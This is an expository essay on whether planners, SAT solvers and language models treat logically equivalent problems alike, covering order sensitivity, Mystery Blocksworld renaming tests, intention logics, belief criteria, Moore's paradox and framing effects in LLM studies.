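In *D-VAL*, Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021) use a looser notion of equivalence, calling two planning models functionally equivalent if they can solve the same problems, even with different plans. For instance, adding an action that combines driving and delivering allows shorter plans but doesn't make any new problem solvable. Their program tries to match the facts of one model with those of the other, and it confirmed every equivalence in their tests in under 43 seconds. It can be inconclusive when several actions in a model have the same effects. It also covers only models with equal numbers of facts, so it couldn't match the courier's task with the version that includes "signed".

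### Counting one action twice

Many planners search by trying actions from the initial state and exploring the most promising results first. They judge how promising a state is with a heuristic, a quick estimate of how many actions remain. The additive heuristic is computed as if actions never made a fact false. A fact that is already true has the value 0. Any other fact has the value 1 plus the total value of the preconditions of an action that produces it, using the action with the lowest total if there are several. The estimate for a state is the total value of the goal facts. The maximum heuristic replaces each of these totals with the largest single value.

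With the goal "delivered", both heuristics give the courier's initial state a value of 1. With the goal "delivered and signed", the additive heuristic gives 1 + 1 = 2, because it counts the same action once for each fact. The maximum heuristic still gives 1.

If every estimate simply doubled, the planner would explore states in the same order. The order can change when the courier has something else to do. Suppose she must also wash the van, which takes two actions, fetching water and washing. These are the estimates after each possible first action:

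| First action | Additive, without "signed" | Additive, with "signed" | Maximum, with or without "signed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fetch water | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Without "signed", the additive heuristic produces a tie, and the planner might break it by taking whichever action the description lists first. With "signed", the planner delivers first. Both choices lead to a plan here, but in a large task an early choice can determine whether the planner finishes within its time limit.

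The maximum heuristic is unaffected by "signed" because it uses only the fact with the highest estimate. This also makes it less informative. It gives the initial state of the larger task a value of 2, although the courier needs three actions. The additive heuristic is often a good guide despite its double counting. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) compared its estimates with the lengths of the shortest plans in three kinds of task and found an average rank correlation of 0.931, where 1 means the two orders agree perfectly.

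### Planners and the order of a description

An even smaller change is to list the same actions and preconditions in a different order. An action with three preconditions and four effects can be written in 3! × 4! = 144 ways, and the choice among them does not affect which plans are valid.

In *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, Howe and Dahlman (2011, first published in 2002) randomly reordered 410 problems in this way. All 13 planners they tested, some of them versions of the same program, solved certain problems in one order but failed on them in another. The most sensitive had mixed results on about 40% of the problems, and the least sensitive on 3% to 4%.

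These percentages understate the effect for weak planners, because a planner that fails on a problem in every order counts as insensitive to order. One of the two least sensitive planners solved 112 problems in every order, 14 in only some orders, and 284 in none. Its results were therefore mixed on 11% of the problems it solved in at least one order. The figure for the most sensitive planners is about 60%.

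Vallati and colleagues ran 12 later planners on 50 random orderings of the models from a 2014 competition. They fixed the planners' random choices where they could and took the median of three runs, so chance is unlikely to explain large differences. The planner Probe solved 104 of the 260 problems with the best orderings and 67 with the worst. It ranked eighth on median performance but could have finished anywhere from second to eleventh. These results are extremes because they combine the best or worst ordering for each kind of problem. A single random ordering would usually matter less.

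The winner, Cedalion, solved 144 or 145 problems whatever the order. It is built on the Fast Downward planning system, which sorts the actions alphabetically before it starts, and Vallati and colleagues suggest that this is why it was so stable. Sorting turns every reordering of the actions into the same list and takes almost no computation. But alphabetical order depends on names, so renaming the actions could still change which one the planner tries first.

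Programs that test whether a logical formula has a solution show a similar sensitivity. They receive the formula as a list of clauses that must all be true. In *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, Biere and Heule (2019) shuffled the clauses, exchanged variables, and replaced some variables with their negations throughout. Only shuffling the clauses produces a logically equivalent formula. Exchanging the variables in "a and not b" gives "b and not a", which has a solution exactly when the original does but is true in a different case.

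Scrambling greatly changed the performance of individual solvers but hardly changed their ranking. It may affect performance because many solvers make their first guesses in the order in which the variables appear, and the person who wrote the formula often numbered related variables together. Biere and Heule also found that every top solver could solve more formulas after the right kind of scrambling. A solver may therefore solve a few more formulas than before without using a better method.

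Order affects whether a solver finishes in time and whether a planner finds a plan that exists, but it does not change the solver's answer.

### Blocks that attack and feast

Renaming is a harder test for language models, which learn from texts where names have meanings. The best-known version uses Blocksworld, a standard set of tasks in which a hand moves blocks between stacks. The benchmark *PlanBench* (2022) includes a disguised form called Mystery Blocksworld, in which picking up a block becomes "attack" and unstacking one becomes "feast". *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists all the substitutions, including "planet" for a block being on the table, "harmony" for the hand being empty, and "craves" for one block being on top of another. A randomized version uses meaningless strings instead of misleading words. The idea comes from the planning researcher Drew McDermott, who disguised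 transport problems this way for a competition in 1998.

Early models almost always failed on disguised problems. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, but only one with misleading names and none with random ones. *PlanBench* reports somewhat higher GPT-4 scores of 26 and 12 on the two disguised versions, but interprets them as evidence of pattern matching, since changing the names shouldn't affect reasoning. That is a reasonable conclusion about GPT-4, though people would probably also make more mistakes if the rules described objects craving one another. A model in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* failed in a more revealing way. After training on ordinary Blocksworld, it often used the original action names in disguised problems, where those names didn't appear.

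OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, did much better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 disguised problems in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), but these problems have at most five blocks, so they are easy for such a planner.

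Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder tasks, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains and replaced every name with a random string for the disguised version. A separate program checked each plan. These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 360:

| System | Meaningful names | Random names | Change |
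|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −30 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Corrêa and colleagues assume that renaming doesn't affect classical planners, so they give Scorpion Maidu the same score in both columns.

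Gemini 3.1 Pro's small drop does not seem to depend much on recognizing the disguised domains. Its written reasoning often identified Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure, so it may have drawn on what it had learned about them in training, but it never identified the remaining four. It lost seven tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others.

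These are net changes. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved three fewer Blocksworld tasks but four more tasks in a transport domain, and some of the difference is probably run-to-run variation. The model also wrote far more reasoning for the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it needed more work even where the result was the same.

Renaming still greatly affects the performance of weaker models. Debnath and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with a growing share of meaningless names. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with no meaningless names to 47.5% with half and 40.0% with all. With only 40 tasks, the margins of error for the first and last figures overlap slightly. But the tasks were identical apart from their names, so the renamed versions were no harder to solve by the rules.

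A planner can be right to use the meanings of names. Someone who describes an object as "fragile" usually means that it breaks easily, even if no rule mentions breakage. Tests with obscured names measure how well a model can plan from the stated rules alone.

### Aims and side effects

In the courier's task, the goals "delivered" and "delivered and signed" allow the same plans. But a courier who intends to deliver the parcel may not intend to get a signature. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue in *Hyperintensional Intention* that intention should not be closed under equivalence, because we need to distinguish what people aim at from the side effects they merely foresee.

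A familiar example is a patient who goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled, knows that it will hurt, and does not intend the pain. Khaitovich and Özgün add a case in which two propositions are equivalent. A citizen intends to pay her taxes to stay out of trouble. She knows that the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, so "her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes go to ceremonies" are true in the same circumstances. Yet she may not intend to fund the ceremonies.

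This failure has a different source from William III's lack of a belief about nuclear war, because the citizen has all the concepts and knows the equivalence. Khaitovich and Özgün's explanation is that people can intend only what they believe they control, and she controls whether she pays but not how the monarch spends the money. An awareness set wouldn't help, since she is aware of the ceremonies.

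Their logic adapts the idea of topic-sensitive content, with a decision problem in place of a topic. Let R(w) be the worlds where the agent's intentions at w are satisfied, f(w) the problem the agent is trying to solve at w, and s(φ) the set of problems that bringing about φ would at least partly solve. The clause for intention, I, is:

w ⊨ Iφ if and only if φ is true at every world in R(w), and f(w) is in s(φ)

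Suppose the courier's problem is what to do with the parcel. Making "delivered" true helps solve it, but making "signed" true helps only with a separate problem about paperwork. Both sentences are true in every world where her intentions are satisfied, but she intends only the delivery. If her problem combined the parcel and the paperwork, she would intend both. Except for pure tautologies with no subject, a compound sentence helps solve a problem only if each atomic sentence in it does. The theory therefore gives the same verdicts as the topic theory on the five test pairs.

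It can also separate two atomic sentences that are true in the same worlds, which Khaitovich and Özgün count as an advantage over a 2023 theory by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein. In that theory, a decision problem is a division of possible worlds. For example, a clerk sells tickets at a station with two platforms, where a train leaves each platform every hour. A customer asks for train (2;13), which leaves platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk intends to sell a ticket for that train but gives no thought to the platform or the time. If the decision problem is only a division of worlds, choosing the train also settles the platform and the time, so the clerk must intend those too.

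In Khaitovich and Özgün's logic, someone who intends a conjunction intends each part, so the argument that closure under equivalence leads to closure under entailment works for intention as well as belief. If filling a tooth always hurts, "the tooth is filled" is equivalent to "the tooth is filled and it hurts". If a patient who intends the first also had to intend the second, the patient would intend the pain.

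A defender of coarse-grained content can reply that none of these equivalences is logical. A monarch could spend taxes on roads, a timetable can change, and some fillings are painless. These possibilities also affect what agents would do. If the courier's firm introduced an action "leave on the doorstep", which delivers a parcel without a signature, a courier who wanted only to deliver could use it, while one who also wanted a signature could not. Possible worlds can represent this difference as long as the model includes worlds where the usual rules fail. The examples then show that intention isn't closed under equivalences that depend on customs or timetables, but they don't show whether it is closed under logical equivalence.

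Khaitovich and Özgün give another example that is harder to answer in this way. A patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment reduces the chance to 50%. They say that by agreeing to treatment, he intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance but doesn't intend to lose them with a 50% chance. No change of custom could make one of these outcomes occur without the other. However, the contrast may come from reading "50%" in two ways. If he intends at least a 50% chance of saving his teeth, he can equally well intend at most a 50% chance of losing them. If "50%" means exactly 50%, he probably intends neither, since he would gladly accept better odds.

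Closure under logical equivalence has a stranger consequence if intending a conjunction means intending each conjunct. "The parcel is delivered" is logically equivalent to "the parcel is delivered, and either it is delivered or the van burns down". A courier who intended every equivalent of her aim would therefore intend that either the parcel is delivered or the van burns down. Khaitovich and Özgün's theory avoids this result because burning the van solves no part of her problem. A defender of closure could accept the result as odd but harmless, since the courier will make the disjunction true by delivering the parcel.

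The theory also has trouble with side effects that people weigh before they act. Khaitovich and Özgün keep a restricted form of closure, under which an agent who intends something also intends its necessary consequences if those consequences help to solve the agent's problem. Suppose the dental patient spends a week deciding whether the filling is worth the pain. If the pain is part of his problem, and the filling can't be painless, the theory implies that he intends the pain. The theory avoids this only if his problem excludes the pain, even though he spent the week weighing it. The natural reason to exclude it is that he can't control whether the filling hurts, but Khaitovich and Özgün leave a formal account of control for later work.

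## Whether uniform answers are a sign of belief or understanding

If a language model says "yes" to one sentence and "no" to a logically equivalent one, it is natural to doubt that it believes either. An argument for this doubt has three premises:

1. An agent that believes a proposition gives the same answer whichever sentence expresses it.
2. Logically equivalent sentences express the same proposition.
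3. Language models often give different answers to logically equivalent sentences.

It follows that, in those cases, the models don't have the belief.

The first two premises are hard to defend together. A mathematician might accept the Axiom of Choice but doubt the Well-Ordering Theorem, each stated together with its background axioms. On the coarse-grained view of content, the second premise is true, so the first implies that she doesn't believe the axiom she accepts. Stalnaker defends that view but would reject the first premise, because he thinks a person can believe a proposition without knowing that a particular sentence expresses it. On a theory that gives the two statements different contents, the second premise is false, and her answers concern different propositions.

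A narrower argument would use only sentences that almost every theory treats as expressing one proposition, such as "P and Q" and "Q and P". The third premise would then need evidence about those sentences, and that evidence varies with the model. In Jiang and Zhai's test about people in a line, GPT-5-mini often changed its answers, but GPT-5.4 rarely did when it reasoned at length, except on the longest lines. Even where a model's answers change, the argument shows at most that it lacks that particular belief, so a model that answers inconsistently about a line of 500 people may still believe that Paris is in France.

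### Criteria for belief in a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for belief inside the model, because its behaviour is limited evidence. A common way to measure people's beliefs is to offer them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings, and it might not care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein want to find an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses in working out what to write. They propose four criteria for calling such a state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

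- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: the marks are close to logically consistent, cover combinations of sentences, and stay the same when a rewording preserves the meaning.
- Uniformity: researchers can read the marks in the same way for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the marks affect what the model writes. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers reverse its mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and it then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the mark.

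Coherence resembles the first premise of the argument, but it applies to a model's marks rather than its answers. A model could mark two equivalent sentences as true and still answer one of the corresponding questions wrong because it parsed "Is it not correct that" incorrectly. Coherence also comes in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, but are coherent enough for theories of belief to be useful.

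Coherence alone can't identify belief. An internal mark for "most Westerners believe this" would also be fairly coherent, as would one for what is true in some imaginary world. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested existing probes on a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences. This may be only a failure of the probes, but weak evidence suggests that the models also contribute to the drop. Other researchers found that true and false statements about cities differ along one direction in a model's activations when affirmative and along another when negative.

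### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although the sentence may well be true. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts the first half presents herself as believing it, and then denies in the second half that she does. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families on sentences of this kind.

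In the test, models judged whether what a speaker named Robin said made sense. Overall, they judged Moore's sentences to make less sense than ordinary sentences but more than outright contradictions, as people do. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the sentences, no family of models accepted the new versions more often than the originals. The researchers then changed the situation so that Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adds, "but I don't believe that." Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off, compared with at most 15 points for two comparison sentences in the same classroom setting.

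Someone who understands the paradox should give the same verdict when only the words change, and a different one when Robin isn't asserting anything. This pattern is better evidence of understanding than invariance alone, because a model that rejected every sentence containing "I don't believe that" would also be consistent across rewordings, but would wrongly reject the sentence when Robin isn't asserting it.

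Zheng and colleagues then tested each model as both speaker and listener. As the speaker, it rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each of 12 situations. As the listener, it rated how likely each situation was, given what Robin had said. In one kind of situation, Robin has good evidence for something but still can't believe it. For example, she has read the inspection reports on a glass skywalk but expects it to give way. As speakers, many of the models would have her say that the skywalk isn't safe, but never "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." As listeners, the same models judged that someone in her position could well say that second sentence.

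Reasoning made such mismatches more common. Without it, the listeners in each family accepted 2% to 34% of the situations that their own speakers had excluded, and with it, 27% to 58%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and don't work out their verdicts from what a speaker would do. Haiku and the Qwen models often mentioned Moore by name in their written reasoning, although such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The study compared speakers and listeners only in models, and people may also recognize that a sentence sounds absurd without being able to say consistently who would use it.

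### The disease problem

People's answers change with wording even when the sentences are short and familiar. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people, and there are two programmes to choose from. One group of people reads the first row of this table and another group reads the second:

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
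| Gain | 200 people are saved | A 1-in-3 chance that all 600 are saved, otherwise none |
| Loss | 400 people die | A 1-in-3 chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 do |

In both rows the gamble saves 200 people on average. People tend to choose the certain option under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording, a pattern psychologists call a framing effect.

Whether the two rows are equivalent depends on how people read the numbers. The gain wording doesn't mention the other 400 people. A reader who takes "200 people are saved" to mean at least 200 will expect the certain option to save more people than the gamble does on average. If the same reader takes "400 people die" to mean at least 400, the certain option saves at most 200. Someone who only wants to save as many lives as possible would then choose the certain option in the first row and the gamble in the second, which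 is what most people do.

Another explanation, from the psychologist Craig McKenzie and his colleagues, is that the choice of wording is informative. A coach who says that a player misses 60% of his shots probably has a lower opinion of him than a coach who says he makes 40%. A listener can sensibly take this into account while knowing that the two statistics are equivalent. It is less clear why participants should do so when an experimenter has assigned the wording at random, though they may not know that.

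An example in *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) leaves less room for different readings of the numbers. It comes from a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, who asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One version gave the number of patients out of 100 who were alive at each stage, and the other gave the number who had died:

| Stage | Surgery, alive | Surgery, dead | Radiation, alive | Radiation, dead |
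|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| One year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| Five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

*Constructive Decision Theory* treats the options in a choice as pieces of text, so a decision-maker need not recognize that, in a group of 100, "68 are alive" and "32 have died" describe the same result. This allows for the framing effect but doesn't explain why people fail to do such an easy subtraction.

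Berto and Özgün (2023), in *The Logic of Framing Effects*, combine topics with memory to explain framing effects. They note that physicians tend to favour surgery when told that its one-month survival rate is 90%, but not when told that its mortality rate in the first month is 10%. Unlike William III, the physicians have all the concepts they need, and neither sentence is hard to parse. In their theory, a belief is active when it is in working memory, which holds only a few items, and passive when it is stored in long-term memory. "The survival rate is 90%" is about survival, so a physician can hold that belief in working memory while everything she knows about mortality stays in long-term memory.

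Berto and Özgün's theory has trouble with negation because, as in the topic theory described earlier, "not" adds no topic. If dying is just not surviving, the two descriptions of surgery have the same topic, and the theory can't distinguish them. It therefore has to give death a topic of its own. This implies that "10% die" should put people off surgery more than "10% do not survive", which researchers could test. Berto and Özgün accept that framing effects can also have other causes, such as word order and emphasis.

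The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects even in agents who know both descriptions fit the same outcome. In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, the Greek fleet is stranded without wind, and Agamemnon can bring the wind back only by sacrificing his daughter. He would rather follow the will of the goddess Artemis than fail his ships and people, and he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He also knows that following Artemis's will means murdering his daughter. Bermúdez thinks such preferences can be rational when each description brings out something that matters. A critic could reply that Agamemnon hasn't yet decided how to weigh his duties and so has no settled preference.

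Bermúdez doesn't defend people's answers in the classic experiments, because the participants usually haven't noticed that the options are equivalent and tend to withdraw their answers when someone points it out. Agamemnon's two descriptions aren't logically equivalent, because Artemis could have demanded something else. So even if his preferences are rational, they don't show that it is ever rational to treat logically equivalent descriptions differently.

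### Framing effects in language models

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models a version of the disease problem and three similar problems about a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire. Each problem appeared in both wordings. In some conditions the models could first read up to four cards with details such as each option's cost and reliability. The table shows how often each model chose the certain option without cards, and the gap between the two wordings with and without them:

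| Model | Gain wording, no cards | Loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 points | 32 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 points | 10 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 points | 4 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 points | 66 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 points | 6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 points | 7 points |

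Most of the reasons on the cards were against the gamble, so the cards may have closed the gap by making the certain option look better under either wording. Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students. When the students had opened no more than one card, their choices differed by 19 points between the wordings. That figure isn't directly comparable, because the students saw the gain and loss wordings on different problems and always in the same order.

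All six models answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite another 2026 study, by Ge and colleagues, which compared 20 models and found that conversational models were sensitive to the frame and reasoning models were not. But that finding may not hold when people ask for advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues asked seven models whether someone should, for example, have a treatment or make an investment. They gave the models either the chance of success or the chance of not succeeding, and the models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases overall and in 33.4% for GPT-5. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the model was given the chance of success to "no" when it was given the chance of not succeeding.

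In a smaller test with three of the models, repeating the same question produced much less disagreement than changing the frame, so random variation doesn't explain the effect. Putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%. This applies the idea behind canonical forms in a limited way, and it works because the two wordings differ in only one respect.

Differences in topic don't explain these results well. "An 80% chance of success" and "a 20% chance of not succeeding" differ by a negation, so on Berto and Özgün's theory both are about success. McKenzie's explanation fits better. People who mention the chance of failure are often worried about it, and a model that has learned this from their writing may become more cautious when a prompt mentions failure.

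A test based only on answers can also miss a framing effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a model called Jev that chose the certain option in 485 of 500 responses under the loss wording, so the gain wording could hardly make it choose that option more often. But the probability it gave for the risky option averaged 34 points higher under the loss wording than under the gain wording.

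In other cases a model may be acting out a framing effect it has read about. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the certain option under both wordings until the prompt named the effect. It then chose that option 99.4% of the time under the gain wording and 37.5% of the time under the loss wording. The gap was even larger for invented scenarios, so the model wasn't just repeating published figures. It may have learned how participants in framing experiments are supposed to behave, in which case its changed answers are weak evidence of how it would choose when the prompt doesn't mention framing.

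### Valid steps that people decline

Following logical form too closely can also be a mistake. *RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2025) uses examples like being told that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and then learning that she isn't in Sweden. Anne must be in Stockholm according to the rule that "P or Q" and "not Q" together imply P. Experiments have found that people typically don't draw this kind of conclusion, because they know that Stockholm is in Sweden.

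They are right not to, because "Anne is in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden" is equivalent to "Anne is in Sweden", given that Stockholm is in Sweden. The second premise therefore contradicts the first. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including the claim that Anne isn't in Stockholm, so the useful response is to ask which premise is wrong.

Chan and colleagues built 12,800 arguments of this kind and paired each with one that has the same form but an acceptable conclusion, for instance by replacing Sweden with Germany. A model gets a pair right only if it rejects the first conclusion and accepts the second, so random guessing would score 25%. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o. Most had mediocre accuracy and tended to apply the rules too rigidly, though newer models may do better.

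The decision-diagram program described earlier would make the same mistake. Let x1 be "Anne is in Stockholm" and x2 be "Anne is in Sweden". Given (x1∨x2)∧¬x2, the program builds the diagram for x1∧¬x2, which implies that Anne is in Stockholm. It makes the same error for every equivalent formula. If someone adds the premise x1→x2, the diagram shrinks to a single output of 0, which reveals the contradiction. But the program can't add that premise itself, because it has no information about what x1 and x2 stand for.

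### Invariance as a test of understanding

Liu and colleagues call logical invariance a central test of logical understanding. The diagram program passes this test completely, so a program can pass it without understanding what a question is about. A defender of the test could reply that the program understands propositional logic and lacks only knowledge of geography. The word "understand" can be used that way, but this use relies on the program's ability to distinguish formulas that aren't equivalent, which invariance doesn't require.

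People can understand logic even though no one treats all logically equivalent propositions alike, so understanding doesn't require perfect uniformity. But it probably requires some, at least for reordered conjunctions and other equivalences that people can see without a proof.

It also matters what an agent does when it discovers that two of its answers conflict. A person will usually withdraw one, as participants in framing experiments often do. The rewording tests described earlier put each version of a question to a model separately, so they don't show whether the model would correct itself if it saw both versions and its two answers.

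### What different failures suggest

GPT-5.4-mini did worst on contrapositives and double negations, but on topic theories the two sentences in each of those pairs express the same belief. A theory with structured contents or open worlds could allow the model to hold one belief without the other, but it could do so for almost any pair of answers. A simpler explanation is that the model had trouble processing the sentence or using information it already had. The model did better when it reasoned more, which supports this explanation, since the extra reasoning gave it no new information about rain or wet ground.

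Some errors also resemble those of people. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives this problem. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? It doesn't, because John could have a queen and someone else a jack while Sally has her king. About 60% of people say that it does. According to the theory the paper uses, people treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers and drop the one that the second premise doesn't seem to match.

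The study tested 38 models on 383 problems designed to produce errors of this kind. The models that users rated more highly were no more accurate, but a larger share of their wrong answers matched the theory's predictions. This correlation was modest, at 0.36, and applies only to problems chosen because people are likely to get them wrong. Reversing the order of the premises made many models less likely to commit the fallacies. The order doesn't change the premises' combined meaning, just as p∧q is equivalent to q∧p, so these errors probably depend on how the models take in the information.

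An access table could describe such failures if its conditions were kinds of wording. For GPT-5.4-mini, one row would cover rules stated directly and another contrapositives. These broad rows would avoid Egan's worry about tables that only list behaviour, because they predict that the model will struggle with contrapositives it hasn't seen. But they wouldn't predict which ones it will get wrong or explain why more reasoning helps.

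A table is more useful for the reversal curse. As with Jack and his neighbours, if the two directions have separate rows, we can predict what a model like GPT-4 will do with families that nobody has asked it about. The table can also account for a model answering the reversed question when the prompt contains the original statement, because the prompt puts the model in a different condition.

Framing effects are harder to fit into a table, because its rows differ in their probabilities while the agent's preferences among outcomes stay the same. In the disease problem, both wordings give the same odds, so a model that takes the certain option to mean 200 survivors and 400 deaths should make the same choice in both rows. GPT-4.1 chose the certain option every time under the gain wording and only 38% of the time under the loss wording. For the table to explain this, the model would have to be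 unsure in the gain row whether the other 400 people die. Researchers could check this by asking the model, after it has chosen, how many people die under the certain option. If it answers 400 under both wordings, the wording has probably changed its preference rather than its information.
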